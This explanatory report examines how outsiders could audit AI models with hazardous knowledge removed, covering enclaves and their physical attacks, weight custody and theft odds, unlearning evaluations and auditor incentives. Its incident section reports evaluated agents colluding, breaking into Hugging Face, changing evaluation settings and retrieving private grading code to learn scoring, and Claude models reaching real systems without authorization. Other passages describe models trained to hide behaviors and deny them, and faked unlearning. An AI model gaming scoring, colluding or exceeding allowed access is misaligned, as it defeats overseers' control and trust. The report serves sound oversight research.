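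Before sending anything sensitive, the auditor checks the report's signature and compares its hashes with the expected ones. The auditor gets the expected hashes by rebuilding the software from its public source code, or relies on someone else who has done so. This works only if every rebuild produces an identical file. The auditor also sends a random number that must appear in the report, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new. The report contains a public key that the enclave has just created, which the auditor uses to set up an encrypted connection that ends inside that enclave.

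The lowest layers, such as the firmware of the chip's security processor, are secret, so nobody outside the manufacturer can rebuild them. Anyone who uses an Intel or AMD enclave has to trust Intel or AMD. According to Trask and colleagues, the cloud company and the chip manufacturer would have to conspire to break the protection.

### Two parties with secrets from each other

The setup so far protects one customer from the owner of a rented computer, but an audit has two parties, who also need protection from each other. Trask and colleagues illustrate how to do this with an old puzzle about two millionaires who want to know which is richer without revealing their bank balances. The millionaires agree on a short public program that takes in both balances, outputs who is richer and erases everything else. Each checks the attestation and then sends in their balance.

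Heron's developer and its auditor can't agree so easily, because some of their code is secret too. The developer's code for running the model contains trade secrets, and the auditor's grading code might reveal how to beat the test. Trask and colleagues propose that each side black out its sensitive lines. A program then checks that the hidden lines use only agreed functions that cannot send data out of the enclave, such as adding two arrays of numbers. Once both sides approve the code, the enclave runs it and releases the result to whichever side they chose in advance.

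The list prevents leaks but not cheating. A developer who wanted the redaction to look effective could write hidden code that uses only harmless arithmetic but lowers the redacted Heron's probability for the right answer whenever a question mentions a virus. An auditor of a redaction should therefore insist on reading the code that runs the models, or on supplying it.

Joint approval also gives the developer a veto over each test. Beers and Toner (2025) point out in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* that in every use of this software up to then, the model's owner could refuse any research question. They suggest legislation requiring owners to accept important research. Whoever rents the machine can also switch the enclave off.

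### The trials of 2024 and 2026

OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes privacy software, ran the first trial in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, as it was then called. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the test, which was deliberately modest. Anthropic provided GPT-2 as a stand-in for its own models, and the institute provided five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions and answers. The enclave ran in Microsoft's cloud, using an Nvidia H100 and AMD's protection for processors. With everyone on the same call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the test and delivering the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that.

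The model and the questions were both public, so the trial tested the procedure more than the protection. The protection was also incomplete, because the institute's researcher could see the model's full architecture and Anthropic could see the institute's evaluation code.

The next trial used real secrets. In July and August 2026, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap commercial model from Google DeepMind. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed, part of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. They covered chemical, biological and nuclear hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm, among other subjects. The model ran in Google's cloud on a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, alongside an Intel processor. AVERI then decrypted the model's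 answers, and its staff graded them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own private prompts, meant to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score. Outsiders learned from the trial that two organizations could each bring a secret to the same machine, but they learned nothing about how safe Gemini was.

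Trask and colleagues put the loss of speed at less than 5 percent, a figure that comes from Nvidia's measurements of the H100 in 2023, not from the trial. They write that legal agreements and code review are now a bigger obstacle than computing.

They also acknowledge the gaps. Rewriting Gemini to use only open-source components would have been too much work, so AVERI accepted some code that it could neither inspect nor check against the list. Outsiders cannot reproduce the individual builds of the enclave's operating system, because each build takes a private signing key as an input. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

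Google therefore owned the model, the machine and the hidden code, and ran the service that confirmed the enclave was genuine. An enclave is meant to protect its users from a dishonest operator, and here the operator was the company under test. Nothing suggests that Google cheated, and half of the paper's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation, so the company deserves some credit for the paper's frankness. But AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent to keep its prompts private. An intelligence agency with a truly secret question would probably want someone other than the company under test to verify the attestation and house the machine.

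### What a redaction audit would add

Each trial put questions to one model, but a redaction audit has to put the same questions to at least two. Fingerprints alone don't show whether the registered file is the one answering, but an enclave could. The approved program could compute the fingerprint of the weights as it loaded them and include it in the result. It could run the original Heron first, keep the answers in encrypted memory, then load the redacted Heron and release only the comparison. Neither trial did this, though for small models it should need no new kind of hardware.

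Large models are harder to test in enclaves. In early 2025, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) wrote in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that nobody knew whether enclaves could handle models with billions of weights. Businesses have since begun to use enclaves on a large scale. In June 2026, Google Cloud (2026) announced that it had worked with Apple, Intel and Nvidia to build a platform for Apple's private AI service. In August, Mitchell (2026) reported in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* on a similar service for testing medical AI on patient records.

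An audit of a frontier model would still go well beyond the published trials. At two bytes per weight, a trillion weights would fill the memory of 25 chips of the kind that ran Gemini, and answering questions takes more memory. Those chips have to exchange data constantly, over connections that also need encryption. The 2024 trial's organisers warned that even the timing of messages between chips in a cluster could leak information about a model. Trask and colleagues name clusters of linked machines as their next step.

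Fine-tuning, which neither trial included, needs still more memory because the training program stores several extra numbers for every weight. A common method takes about 16 bytes per weight, so the trillion-weight model would need 200 chips. The largest model in the protein study by Maiwald and colleagues, with 3 billion weights, would need about 48 gigabytes and might just fit on one chip.

An enclave would simplify cleanup after a fine-tuning attack. The attack leaves behind an altered model, which somebody has to erase if the test runs on an ordinary machine. In an enclave, that model becomes unreadable when the chip destroys its temporary key, provided the approved program never sent a copy out. The auditor could also use hazardous documents in the attack without showing them to the developer.

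The approval procedure is poorly suited to these attacks. An auditor rarely knows in advance which attack will work, and may change the program dozens of times. If each of 40 versions needed the 27 minutes of discussion that the 2024 trial took, the two sides would spend 18 hours on calls. They could instead approve a flexible program once and let the auditor change its settings in private. But the more a program can do, the harder it is for the developer to be sure that no combination of settings will leak the weights.

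Trask and colleagues mention that some high-stakes evaluations look inside the model, for instance by reading its internal signals or changing them to see how its answers change. They did not report doing this inside the enclave, but in principle the auditor's program could, since the weights and signals are already in the protected memory. However, what the program could send out would be limited. Bucknall and colleagues note that even the probabilities a model gives to its next word can reveal details of its design, and they expect developers to keep internal signals private if someone could use them to reconstruct the model. The analysis would therefore have to finish inside the enclave and produce a short summary, so the auditor could not browse the signals and follow up on anything odd.

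Limiting the size of the output protects the weights very well. If each test could release only a kilobyte, a thief would need two billion tests to extract a two-terabyte model. The same limit does little to contain dangerous knowledge, because a kilobyte can hold a useful paragraph of instructions. In the Gemini trial, AVERI's staff received and read the model's answers. That was acceptable for a model that Google already sells to the public with safeguards, but the original Heron's answers about virus transmission should not leave the enclave.

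Multiple-choice questions are easy to handle, since the program can mark the answers and release a score. Written answers need either a second model inside the enclave to grade them, which would use more memory, or human experts in a guarded room, which would make the audit rely on the guards and experts as well as the chip. Tlaie and Farrell also suggest differential privacy, which adds random noise to published results so that nobody can infer individual records from them. The noise would not make an answer about a pathogen safe to read, and it would make the scores less precise.

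The trials have shown only that one side can send private questions to the other side's private model and receive the answers. A redaction audit also requires comparing two models, fine-tuning them, inspecting their internal signals and grading hazardous answers out of sight, none of which has been demonstrated yet.

### Attacks on the chips

Researchers published three physical attacks on enclaves in 2025, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. The first two worked only against an older type of memory, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*, while TEE.fail also works on current servers. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attack requires physical access to the machine and less than 1,000 dollars of equipment. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around 170,000 dollars.

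The attack affects Intel's and AMD's protections, including the Intel technology used in the Gemini trial and the AMD technology used in 2024. From an Intel machine officially listed as fully trusted and up to date, the researchers obtained a key that certifies attestations, which let them sign false reports. They also passed Nvidia's attestation while running programs on Nvidia chips without any protection.

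This undermines the claim that a cloud company and a manufacturer would have to conspire, because an operator who can open the machine may be able to act alone. The damage would also go beyond leaked data, because a false report can hide a change of software. A developer could then read the auditor's questions or replace the original Heron with a weaker model.

The manufacturers replied that their products were never meant to stop such attacks. In its announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel kept its earlier position that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it cannot fix the memory encryption in its current chips with an update.

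The manufacturers' position makes sense for a hospital that rents a server from a large cloud company. The hospital mostly worries about hackers and other customers, and can reasonably rely on the company's guards to keep strangers away from the hardware. Auditors can't rely on guards in the same way if the guards' employer also owns the model under test.

Some attacks need no physical tampering. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to research showing that a malicious cloud operator might infer sensitive data by observing how a protected program uses resources it shares with the rest of the machine, such as fast memory. Intel says careful programming inside the enclave can prevent this, so whoever writes the test program would have to protect against it, and reviewers would have to check that protection. Nvidia's side would be especially hard to assess, since *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*,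 a study of the security of Nvidia's enclaves, describes the system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect.

After TEE.fail, some services began checking where a chip is or accepting only specific chips known to be in secure buildings. Either precaution would make an audit safer, but both require trusting whoever guards the building, and enclaves were supposed to reduce the need for that kind of trust.

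Where the machine is kept determines what a successful attack could achieve. If it is at Heron's developer, a dishonest operator could spoil the audit but would gain no weights, because the developer already has them. If it is at an institute or an escrow company, a dishonest employee might get the original Heron's weights. A neutral data center would keep the machine away from both sides, but its staff could try to steal from either.

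### Storing the weights between tests

An enclave protects the weights only while it is running, so someone has to store them between tests.

The safest way to do this is to encrypt the file and release the key only to a machine with the right attestation. When an auditor wants to run a test, the enclave sends its signed report to a key server. The server checks the report's signature and compares its hashes with a list of approved software. If they match, the server sends the key, encrypted so that only that enclave can read it. The enclave decrypts the weights in its protected memory and runs the test. When it stops, its copy of the key disappears. The people who store the file and operate the machine can do their jobs without seeing the weights.

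Control of the model then passes to whoever can edit the list, because they could approve a program that copies out the weights. The list can't be fixed permanently, since each security update changes a hash and the server should stop accepting old versions found to have flaws. Several holders could share control of the list by each keeping part of the key and releasing it only after checking the report. A forged attestation could still deceive all of them at once, so they would also need to specify which chips may receive the key and who guards those chips. None of this would reveal whether the developer had kept an unencrypted copy after training.

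Enclaves can therefore control how people use a reference model, but developers and auditors must still decide who should keep it. If the developer stores the encrypted file and runs the key server, the auditor can keep the questions private, but the developer can still delete the file or refuse to release the key. An escrow holder could prevent that by storing the file and running the key server itself. Its staff could run approved tests without being able to read the weights, as long as none of them tampered with the chips.

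## How much each arrangement adds to the risk of theft

A developer that keeps no reference model can't have one stolen. Every other arrangement leaves at least one complete copy, or the means to assemble one, and some create new copies. How much this matters depends partly on how well the holders guard the weights and partly on whether a thief could get the same knowledge more easily elsewhere.

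### Five levels of security

The usual measure of protection against theft is the set of five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, an American research organization. The report sorts attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and each security level should stop one class and all the weaker ones. It also lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, and draws on interviews with 32 experts.

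| Level | Strongest attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates, and insiders such as disgruntled employees |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those agencies |

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes the attackers in the last row as having expertise years ahead of anything public.

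Two of RAND's 38 routes to theft directly concern who holds the models. One is extra copies with weaker protection, and the other is vendors with access to sensitive information. The experts also broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, and every new holder adds more insiders.

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). But the company had already conceded in its August risk report that its protections were not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, or states using chains of previously unknown software flaws, and that no leading developer could stop these attackers. A security blogger's commentary,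 *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic listed ten protective measures, including two-person approval for access to weights, and redacted its caveats on six of them.

Reaching a higher level would be expensive for a developer. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official, told the Financial Times that the companies would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict what employees can access. These measures could also slow the development of new models, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026).

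Isolating the model is much less of a burden for a holder that keeps the original Heron only for audits. RAND assumed that a leading model has to be available online to customers, which limits how far its owner can isolate it. A model kept for audits can stay on a disconnected machine until someone needs it. An institute or escrow holder might therefore protect this one file better than the developer can protect its whole business, but the benefit is lost if the developer keeps its own copy on a busier network.

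The outside holder would also need the code and design details needed to run the model. In a July 2026 extension of the five levels, RAND notes that weights can be kept in one place, while know-how is spread across code, documents and people. Handing over Heron would therefore expose some of the developer's trade secrets as well as the model's virology knowledge.

No government testing institute appears to have a public rating on this scale. Governments have more secure places to run a model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists a version of Claude with fewer refusals for national security work, which runs in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds. Users need a security clearance and an accredited network. However, a classified network does not necessarily meet level 5. RAND's examples of organizations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security include several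 American intelligence agencies. The press reports it cites concern the NSA's loss of secrets and WikiLeaks' acquisition of CIA hacking tools, which, like the original Heron, were dangerous files that needed to stay in the building.

Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, has since proposed a national effort to reach level 5. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo warns that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources. The protection at a building that meets level 3 today could therefore become inadequate even if its security stays the same.

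### What extra copies do to the odds

Suppose each holder has a 5 percent chance of a breach each year, and a breach at one holder doesn't make a breach at another more likely. Nobody has published a rate, so the 5 percent is an invented figure for comparing the arrangements.

| Where the reference model is | Chance of theft in a year |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0% |
| One holder | 5% |
| The developer and one outside holder | 9.8% |
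| Five holders, each with a complete copy | 22.6% |
| Five holders, any three of whom can open it | 0.12% |

With five complete copies, the thief fails only if all five holders stay secure, so the chance of theft is 1 − 0.95⁵. With a divided key, the thief has to breach at least three:

*10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012*

The multiplier 10 is the number of ways to choose three holders out of five, and 5 is the number of ways to choose four. The calculation assumes that the thief already has the encrypted weights and that the developer has deleted its copy. If the developer kept its copy, the chance of theft would again be about 5.1 percent.

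The 0.12 percent chance of theft assumes that the holders' pieces are exposed independently of one another. If all five holders use the same key-splitting software, and there is a 1 percent chance that someone finds a flaw in it that exposes every piece, the chance of theft rises to about 1.1 percent. The shared flaw accounts for nine tenths of that risk, and adding more holders would not reduce the risk from the flaw.

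The correlation could be stronger. The 5 percent might be the chance that a leading intelligence agency decides it wants Heron, and an agency that can breach one holder at level 3 can probably breach the others. In the extreme case, where the agency always gets into all of them or none, the chance of theft is 5 percent for a single copy, for five copies and for the divided key, so dividing the key gives no protection and extra copies add no risk. The table is more believable for criminals and careless employees, since bribing an engineer in one organization has no particular effect on an engineer in another.

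Holders also differ in how likely they are to be breached. If a developer has a 20 percent chance of a breach and an institute has a 1 percent chance, giving the institute a second copy raises the total risk only from 20 to 20.8 percent. Moving the model to the institute and deleting the developer's copy cuts the risk to 1 percent. But if the developer's risk is 5 percent and the new holder's is 20, a second copy raises the total to 24 percent. An auditor choosing an outside holder should ask first whether the developer will delete its copy, and then whether the new holder is at least as secure.

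To keep the risk of theft low over many years, the holders of a divided key need to replace their pieces regularly. At a risk of 5 percent a year, a single copy has a 40 percent chance of being stolen within ten years. If the five holders replace their pieces every year and destroy the old ones, a thief has to breach three of them in the same year, and the ten-year risk is about 1.2 percent. If they never replace the pieces, the ten-year risk is 32 percent.

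All these figures for the divided key cover only storage, not the days when the whole model runs for an audit. Ten days of testing a year on a machine with the same 5 percent annual risk would add about 0.14 percentage points, slightly more than a full year of divided storage. The real figure is probably higher, because a test brings in new people and software. A secure enclave would let fewer people read the weights during those ten days, but the machine's operator would still need watching because of the physical attacks published in 2025.

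Giving outside auditors access to a model on the developer's machines adds no stored copy, so it does not change the first term of the calculation. The auditors' accounts, equipment and contractors can still add risk.

### Breaches so far

Too few leaks are publicly known to replace the invented 5 percent with a measured rate. In 2024 RAND counted one case, and arguably two, in which a leading model's weights had permanently leaked. The models came from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. Meta had been giving its weights to approved researchers when someone posted them online, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of an early customer. Both companies had given copies to outsiders before the leak, although neither guarded its model as a developer would guard the original Heron.

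Thefts by states may be missing from this record. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that most of the well-funded state attacks they knew about had never become public.

Unauthorized access to an unreleased model is better documented. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would let a limited number of companies test Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous for general release. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to the model the same day and kept using it, though not for hacking. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that one member of the forum worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. Anthropic said it had no sign that the activity went beyond the contractor or affected its own systems.

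Anthropic's August risk report describes what may be the same incident, although it refers to contractors who label data. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that a few of them used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview for roughly two weeks without the classifiers that block biological requests. Nobody took weights or customer data, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

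Anthropic also disclosed a much larger lapse on the same platforms. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people working for outside vendors could use its models without those biological classifiers. A setting had also turned off logging of what the classifiers would have flagged. Many vendors had no screening that could have kept out someone trying to make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic later searched the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse. These people were authorized to use the models, so this was a failure of safeguards rather than theft, but it shows how far access can spread through vendors even when the weights are not moved.

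A model being tested can also be a threat. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". METR investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. On 19 July, according to an OpenAI account quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), five agents also ran commands on OpenAI's research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

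These accounts describe the theft of grading code, not weights. But a custodian who runs an agent made from the original Heron would have a capable attacker inside its systems, a risk that a scale built around human thieves doesn't fully measure. The changed settings are a separate concern for an audit, because they could spoil the comparison between two models even if nothing was stolen.

Outside testers have had similar trouble. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models, running without cyber safeguards, gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. This happened because a mistake in setting up a third party's test environment left the models connected to the internet. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic noticed only after a review prompted by the events at OpenAI. The UK institute's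 incident that July also involved real people outside its tests, so within a short period developers, private testers and a government body all failed to contain models.

The recent cases support giving outsiders access rather than copies, since Anthropic could shut out the contractors who reached Mythos Preview. They also suggest that access is not necessarily safe. Anyone who gives an auditor access to the original Heron should know which of the auditor's contractors can reach it, and should keep the model under test off the network that holds the weights.

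### What a thief would gain

RAND leaves published models out of its framework because there is no point in guarding one copy of a file that anyone can download. There is similarly little point in guarding a reference model whose knowledge is easy to get in other ways.

Instead of stealing the unredacted model, a patient thief could wait for a public model with the same abilities. Maiwald and colleagues expect that, without better safeguards, open-weight models may keep giving the public the dangerous abilities of leading models a few months after the leading models are released. *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (CBS News, 2026) reported in October that researchers thought such models were helping China close the gap with the United States. If a downloadable model will know as much virology as the original Heron by spring, elaborate custody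 of Heron would protect the public only until then.

A thief could also start from the redacted model. If its weights are public, fine-tuning might restore what the developer removed. Maiwald and colleagues did this with their protein models for less than 100 dollars of computing. The restored model is nearly as good as the original in other respects. In the protein models with 650 million weights, restoring the viral knowledge worsened the score on non-viral proteins by 0.011 to 0.026, compared with an earlier gap of 0.36 to 0.44 on viral proteins. Someone who can do this has little reason to steal the unredacted model, so on this view strict custody is expensive and adds little protection.

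The low prices apply only if the thief already has the right data and knows how to use it. Maiwald and colleagues acknowledge that some people who would misuse a model may currently lack the skill to fine-tune one. Data on the practical details of growing and spreading a pathogen may be scattered, unpublished or hard to recognise, and someone who could pick out the useful documents would already have much of the expertise they wanted from the model. A thief with the reference model could skip the data collection and fine-tuning, and would need only enough chips to run it. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a leading model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

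Open-weight models will catch up on hazardous biology only if their developers leave that knowledge in, so a thief may not be able to get it just by waiting. The August risk report, according to the commentary on it, also identifies a growing incentive to steal model weights as developers close other ways of using their models without safeguards.

The audit can help the custodian decide how strictly to guard the reference model, which is the original Heron. It measures the cost of restoring the removed knowledge, which is roughly what a thief would save by stealing the original instead of restoring the redacted model. If the auditor can restore everything for 80 dollars using public papers, the reference model deserves hardly more protection than the redacted one, and the developer has a worse problem because the redacted model is the one on sale. If the best attack recovers only a tenth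 of the lost knowledge after months of work, a thief would gain a great deal by stealing the reference model. The custodian should therefore start with strict protection and relax it only if an audit finds a cheap way to restore the knowledge.

What a thief would gain also depends on who the thief is. A small group without a virologist would gain most from the original Heron's biology, but is unlikely to have the skills to defeat level 3. A state that can defeat level 3 can also hire virologists, so it would probably want the model for its hacking ability or general skill, and a separately stored virology module would give it little of either. If a state did steal biological knowledge, the main danger is that it might lose the file or pass it on, as happened when Meta's model spread from approved researchers to the public.

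Level 3 may therefore be a defensible minimum for a biology module kept apart from the rest of the model, provided the holder can keep insiders from copying it. Level 3 is too weak for a reference model with advanced hacking knowledge, because the agencies most able to steal that model also have the most immediate use for it.

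## How access and independence change what an audit finds

Strict custody makes a reference model harder to steal, but it can also keep auditors from running the tests most likely to find surviving knowledge. An auditor may be able to question a model, read or change its internal signals while it answers, or fine-tune it. None of this requires custody of the weights. But Brundage and colleagues note that in practice outsiders often get only an interface for sending questions, and the developer decides whether to grant even that.

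### Asking questions and changing the weights

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, measured how much an auditor misses by only asking a model questions. They used eight unlearning methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights. They tested 65 models: eight versions from each method and one model published by another team. Of their 11 attacks, five changed only the prompt. The other six tampered with the model itself: two altered its internal signals, one deleted some of its weights, and three fine-tuned it. Each attack had to work on any question, which guards against attacks that supply the answer themselves, as some soft-token attacks do.

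The test was the biology part of WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. The original model answered 70 percent correctly, compared with 25 percent expected from guessing. The table gives the score for the best version from each of five of the methods, along with the share recovered, calculated using the earlier formula.

| Unlearning method | After unlearning | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Share recovered by tampering |
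|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting (circuit breaking) | 26% | 28% | 66% | 91% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | all |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 88% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 70% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 19% |

An auditor who could only ask the model questions would probably have approved representation rerouting, since the best prompt recovered only about 5 percent of the lost score. TAR resisted tampering much better, but it badly damaged the model, whose score on a test of written answers fell from 0.78 to 0.12.

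No fine-tuning attack used more than 16 steps or 128 examples. With six of the eight methods, a single step raised the score by more than 25 points. That is very little material for relearning a subject, so most of the knowledge had presumably survived. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes a clearer case, in which Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned a model treated with RMU on as few as ten unrelated examples, which can't have taught it virology, and restored most of its hazardous ability.

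Fine-tuning is also informative about models whose weights will stay secret, because it hints at what future prompts might extract. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of five prompt attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute then tried its own private prompt attack, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. These results all come from versions of one fairly small model answering multiple-choice questions, and Che and colleagues warn that other models may behave differently.

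The verdict can change when auditors don't fine-tune the model. In a later study, *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) attacked unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B with prompts alone. Their RMU model's score on the biology questions rose only from 25 to 28 percent, and they judged the erasure robust. Harsher unlearning may explain part of the difference between the two studies, because it had also lowered their model's score on a general knowledge test from 60 to 40 percent, while the RMU model in the earlier study lost only five points.

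Prompts did expose failures in other methods. A model treated with one called simNPO went from 26 to 60 percent. An auditor who can only prompt a model can therefore show that a redaction failed, but has very weak evidence that one worked.

Unlearning methods may improve. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) presents one that keeps scores on hacking questions much lower after fine-tuning, though it describes current methods in general as fragile. *TamperBench* (2026) collects tampering attacks and defenses in one toolkit, so different custodians could at least run the same tests.

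An auditor needs time as well as permission. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the EU's code of practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. A week is enough to run a prepared set of questions, but it is short for fine-tuning attacks, which an auditor has to adjust and rerun when they fail. An independent holder has no product launch date to meet, so it could let the auditor continue until the attacks stopped improving.

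### What the internal signals add

The evidence for reading a model's internal signals is more mixed. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and to deny them. An AI investigator then tried to identify the behaviors using different tools. With ordinary chat, it succeeded in 35.5 percent of attempts. The best tool, which had another model write many openings for the tested model to continue, raised this to 58 percent without access to internal signals. None of the tools that read or altered those signals did as well, and one cut the success rate to 22.3 percent.

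Part of the problem was the investigator, which often ignored a tool or couldn't separate the tool's useful output from noise. A skilled human might do better. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a team with a model's weights and training data found its hidden objective, and a team with only an interface did not. Both experiments concern behavior that someone added to a model, so they are indirect evidence about knowledge that someone tried to remove.

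Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?*, tested removal using facts about famous people. They scored each reply from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the right answer, and the original Llama 3 model scored 0.79. After they ran training in reverse on texts about 30 people, the model scored 0.27 when asked plainly, 0.44 under the best prompt attack, and 0.54 when they altered its internal signals. When they instead trained the model to say it didn't know, it scored 0.53 when they altered its internal signals and 0.81 when they told it to play an absolutely obedient agent. The measure is rough, since several unlearned models beat the original's score before any attack. Even so, an auditor would want to try both prompt attacks and changes to internal signals, because neither recovered the most knowledge in every case.

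### Answers that only look like forgetting

Unlike the honest but perhaps mistaken developer considered so far, a dishonest one can leave the dangerous knowledge in place and change what the auditor sees. Goyal and colleagues simulated a mild version of this deception with 1,500 small classifiers. The simulated developer sometimes reported the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor had chosen. Access to the model's internals helped catch these substitutions more than extra queries or computing did, and access to the early hidden layers helped most.

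*Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, November 2026) presents two ways to fake unlearning in image classifiers. When asked to forget a whole category, such as every picture of one person, the provider retrains only the last layer. The model then gives confused answers about that person, although everything beneath that layer is unchanged. When asked to forget particular pictures, the provider leaves the model unchanged and adds a program that recognizes those pictures and returns answers taken from similar pictures the model never trained on. Three standard checks that examine only outputs accepted the faked category removals 97.0 percent of the time and the faked picture removals 97.7 percent of the time.

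The alternative that Zhou and colleagues propose compares the signals inside the original model and the supposedly unlearned one as both process the same pictures. For each picture, it measures four things:

- whether different units inside the network respond
- whether the overall pattern of signals has shifted
- whether the picture now has different nearest neighbors among a set of reference pictures
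- whether it fits less well among pictures with the same label

The check takes the same measurements on pictures the provider was meant to keep, so that a general change in the model doesn't count as forgetting. It accepts the removal if at least two of the four changes are larger than expected by chance. For category removals, it rejected 99.5 percent of the fakes and accepted about 99 percent of the genuine ones. For picture removals, it rejected 99.8 percent of the fakes and accepted about 95 percent of the genuine ones.

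These numbers are impressive, but the problem is narrow. The main experiments used three standard image networks and requests to remove either one category or a tenth of the training pictures. Nobody has shown that the check works on a language model, and Zhou and colleagues leave generative models to future work. An auditor of hazardous knowledge also has no ready list of items to test, as there is with pictures. Someone would have to choose texts that cover virology, and the comparison would miss any knowledge those texts left out.

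A more basic problem is that the check looks for a change in how the model processes the forgotten material, and a model can change in that way without losing the knowledge. RMU scrambles internal signals when a hazardous subject comes up, so a model treated with it might well pass. Yet tampering raised such a model's score from 26 back to 57 percent. Zhou and colleagues argue that forging the internal changes would cost a provider at least as much as real unlearning, but they did not try it, and a provider using RMU would not need to forge the changes because RMU produces them.

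The check also often passes incomplete removals. When the provider carried out only three quarters of the requested removal, it still passed the check 84 percent of the time for categories and 65 percent of the time for individual pictures. If the request were to remove virology knowledge, the quarter left in the model could include the part that matters most.

For the original Heron, the comparison would be a good way to catch a filter presented as unlearning, provided a fine-tuning attack followed. It requires the original model, so a developer that deletes Heron can no longer run this check either. It also works only if the machine reports the signals accurately. A developer running the comparison on its own servers could send back false ones, and an auditor would need something like a secure enclave to rule that out.

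### Who picks and pays the auditor

Even an auditor who finds the truth may have reasons not to report it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the best experiment on this, run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Heavily polluting plants there had to submit a yearly audit from a firm that they chose and paid. An auditor could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its license for a false report. But plants were paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than it typically cost to take the required measurements, which suggests that some auditors weren't taking them.

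The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left about half under the old system. For the others, chosen at random, they changed four things:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year.
3. They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, without warning.
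4. In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings agreed with the repeated ones.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit. For particulates, an air pollutant, they reported 7 percent of plants over the limit, while the independent engineers found 59 percent over. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent of readings. Firms that audited plants under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not simply come from better auditors. The plants responded by polluting less, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

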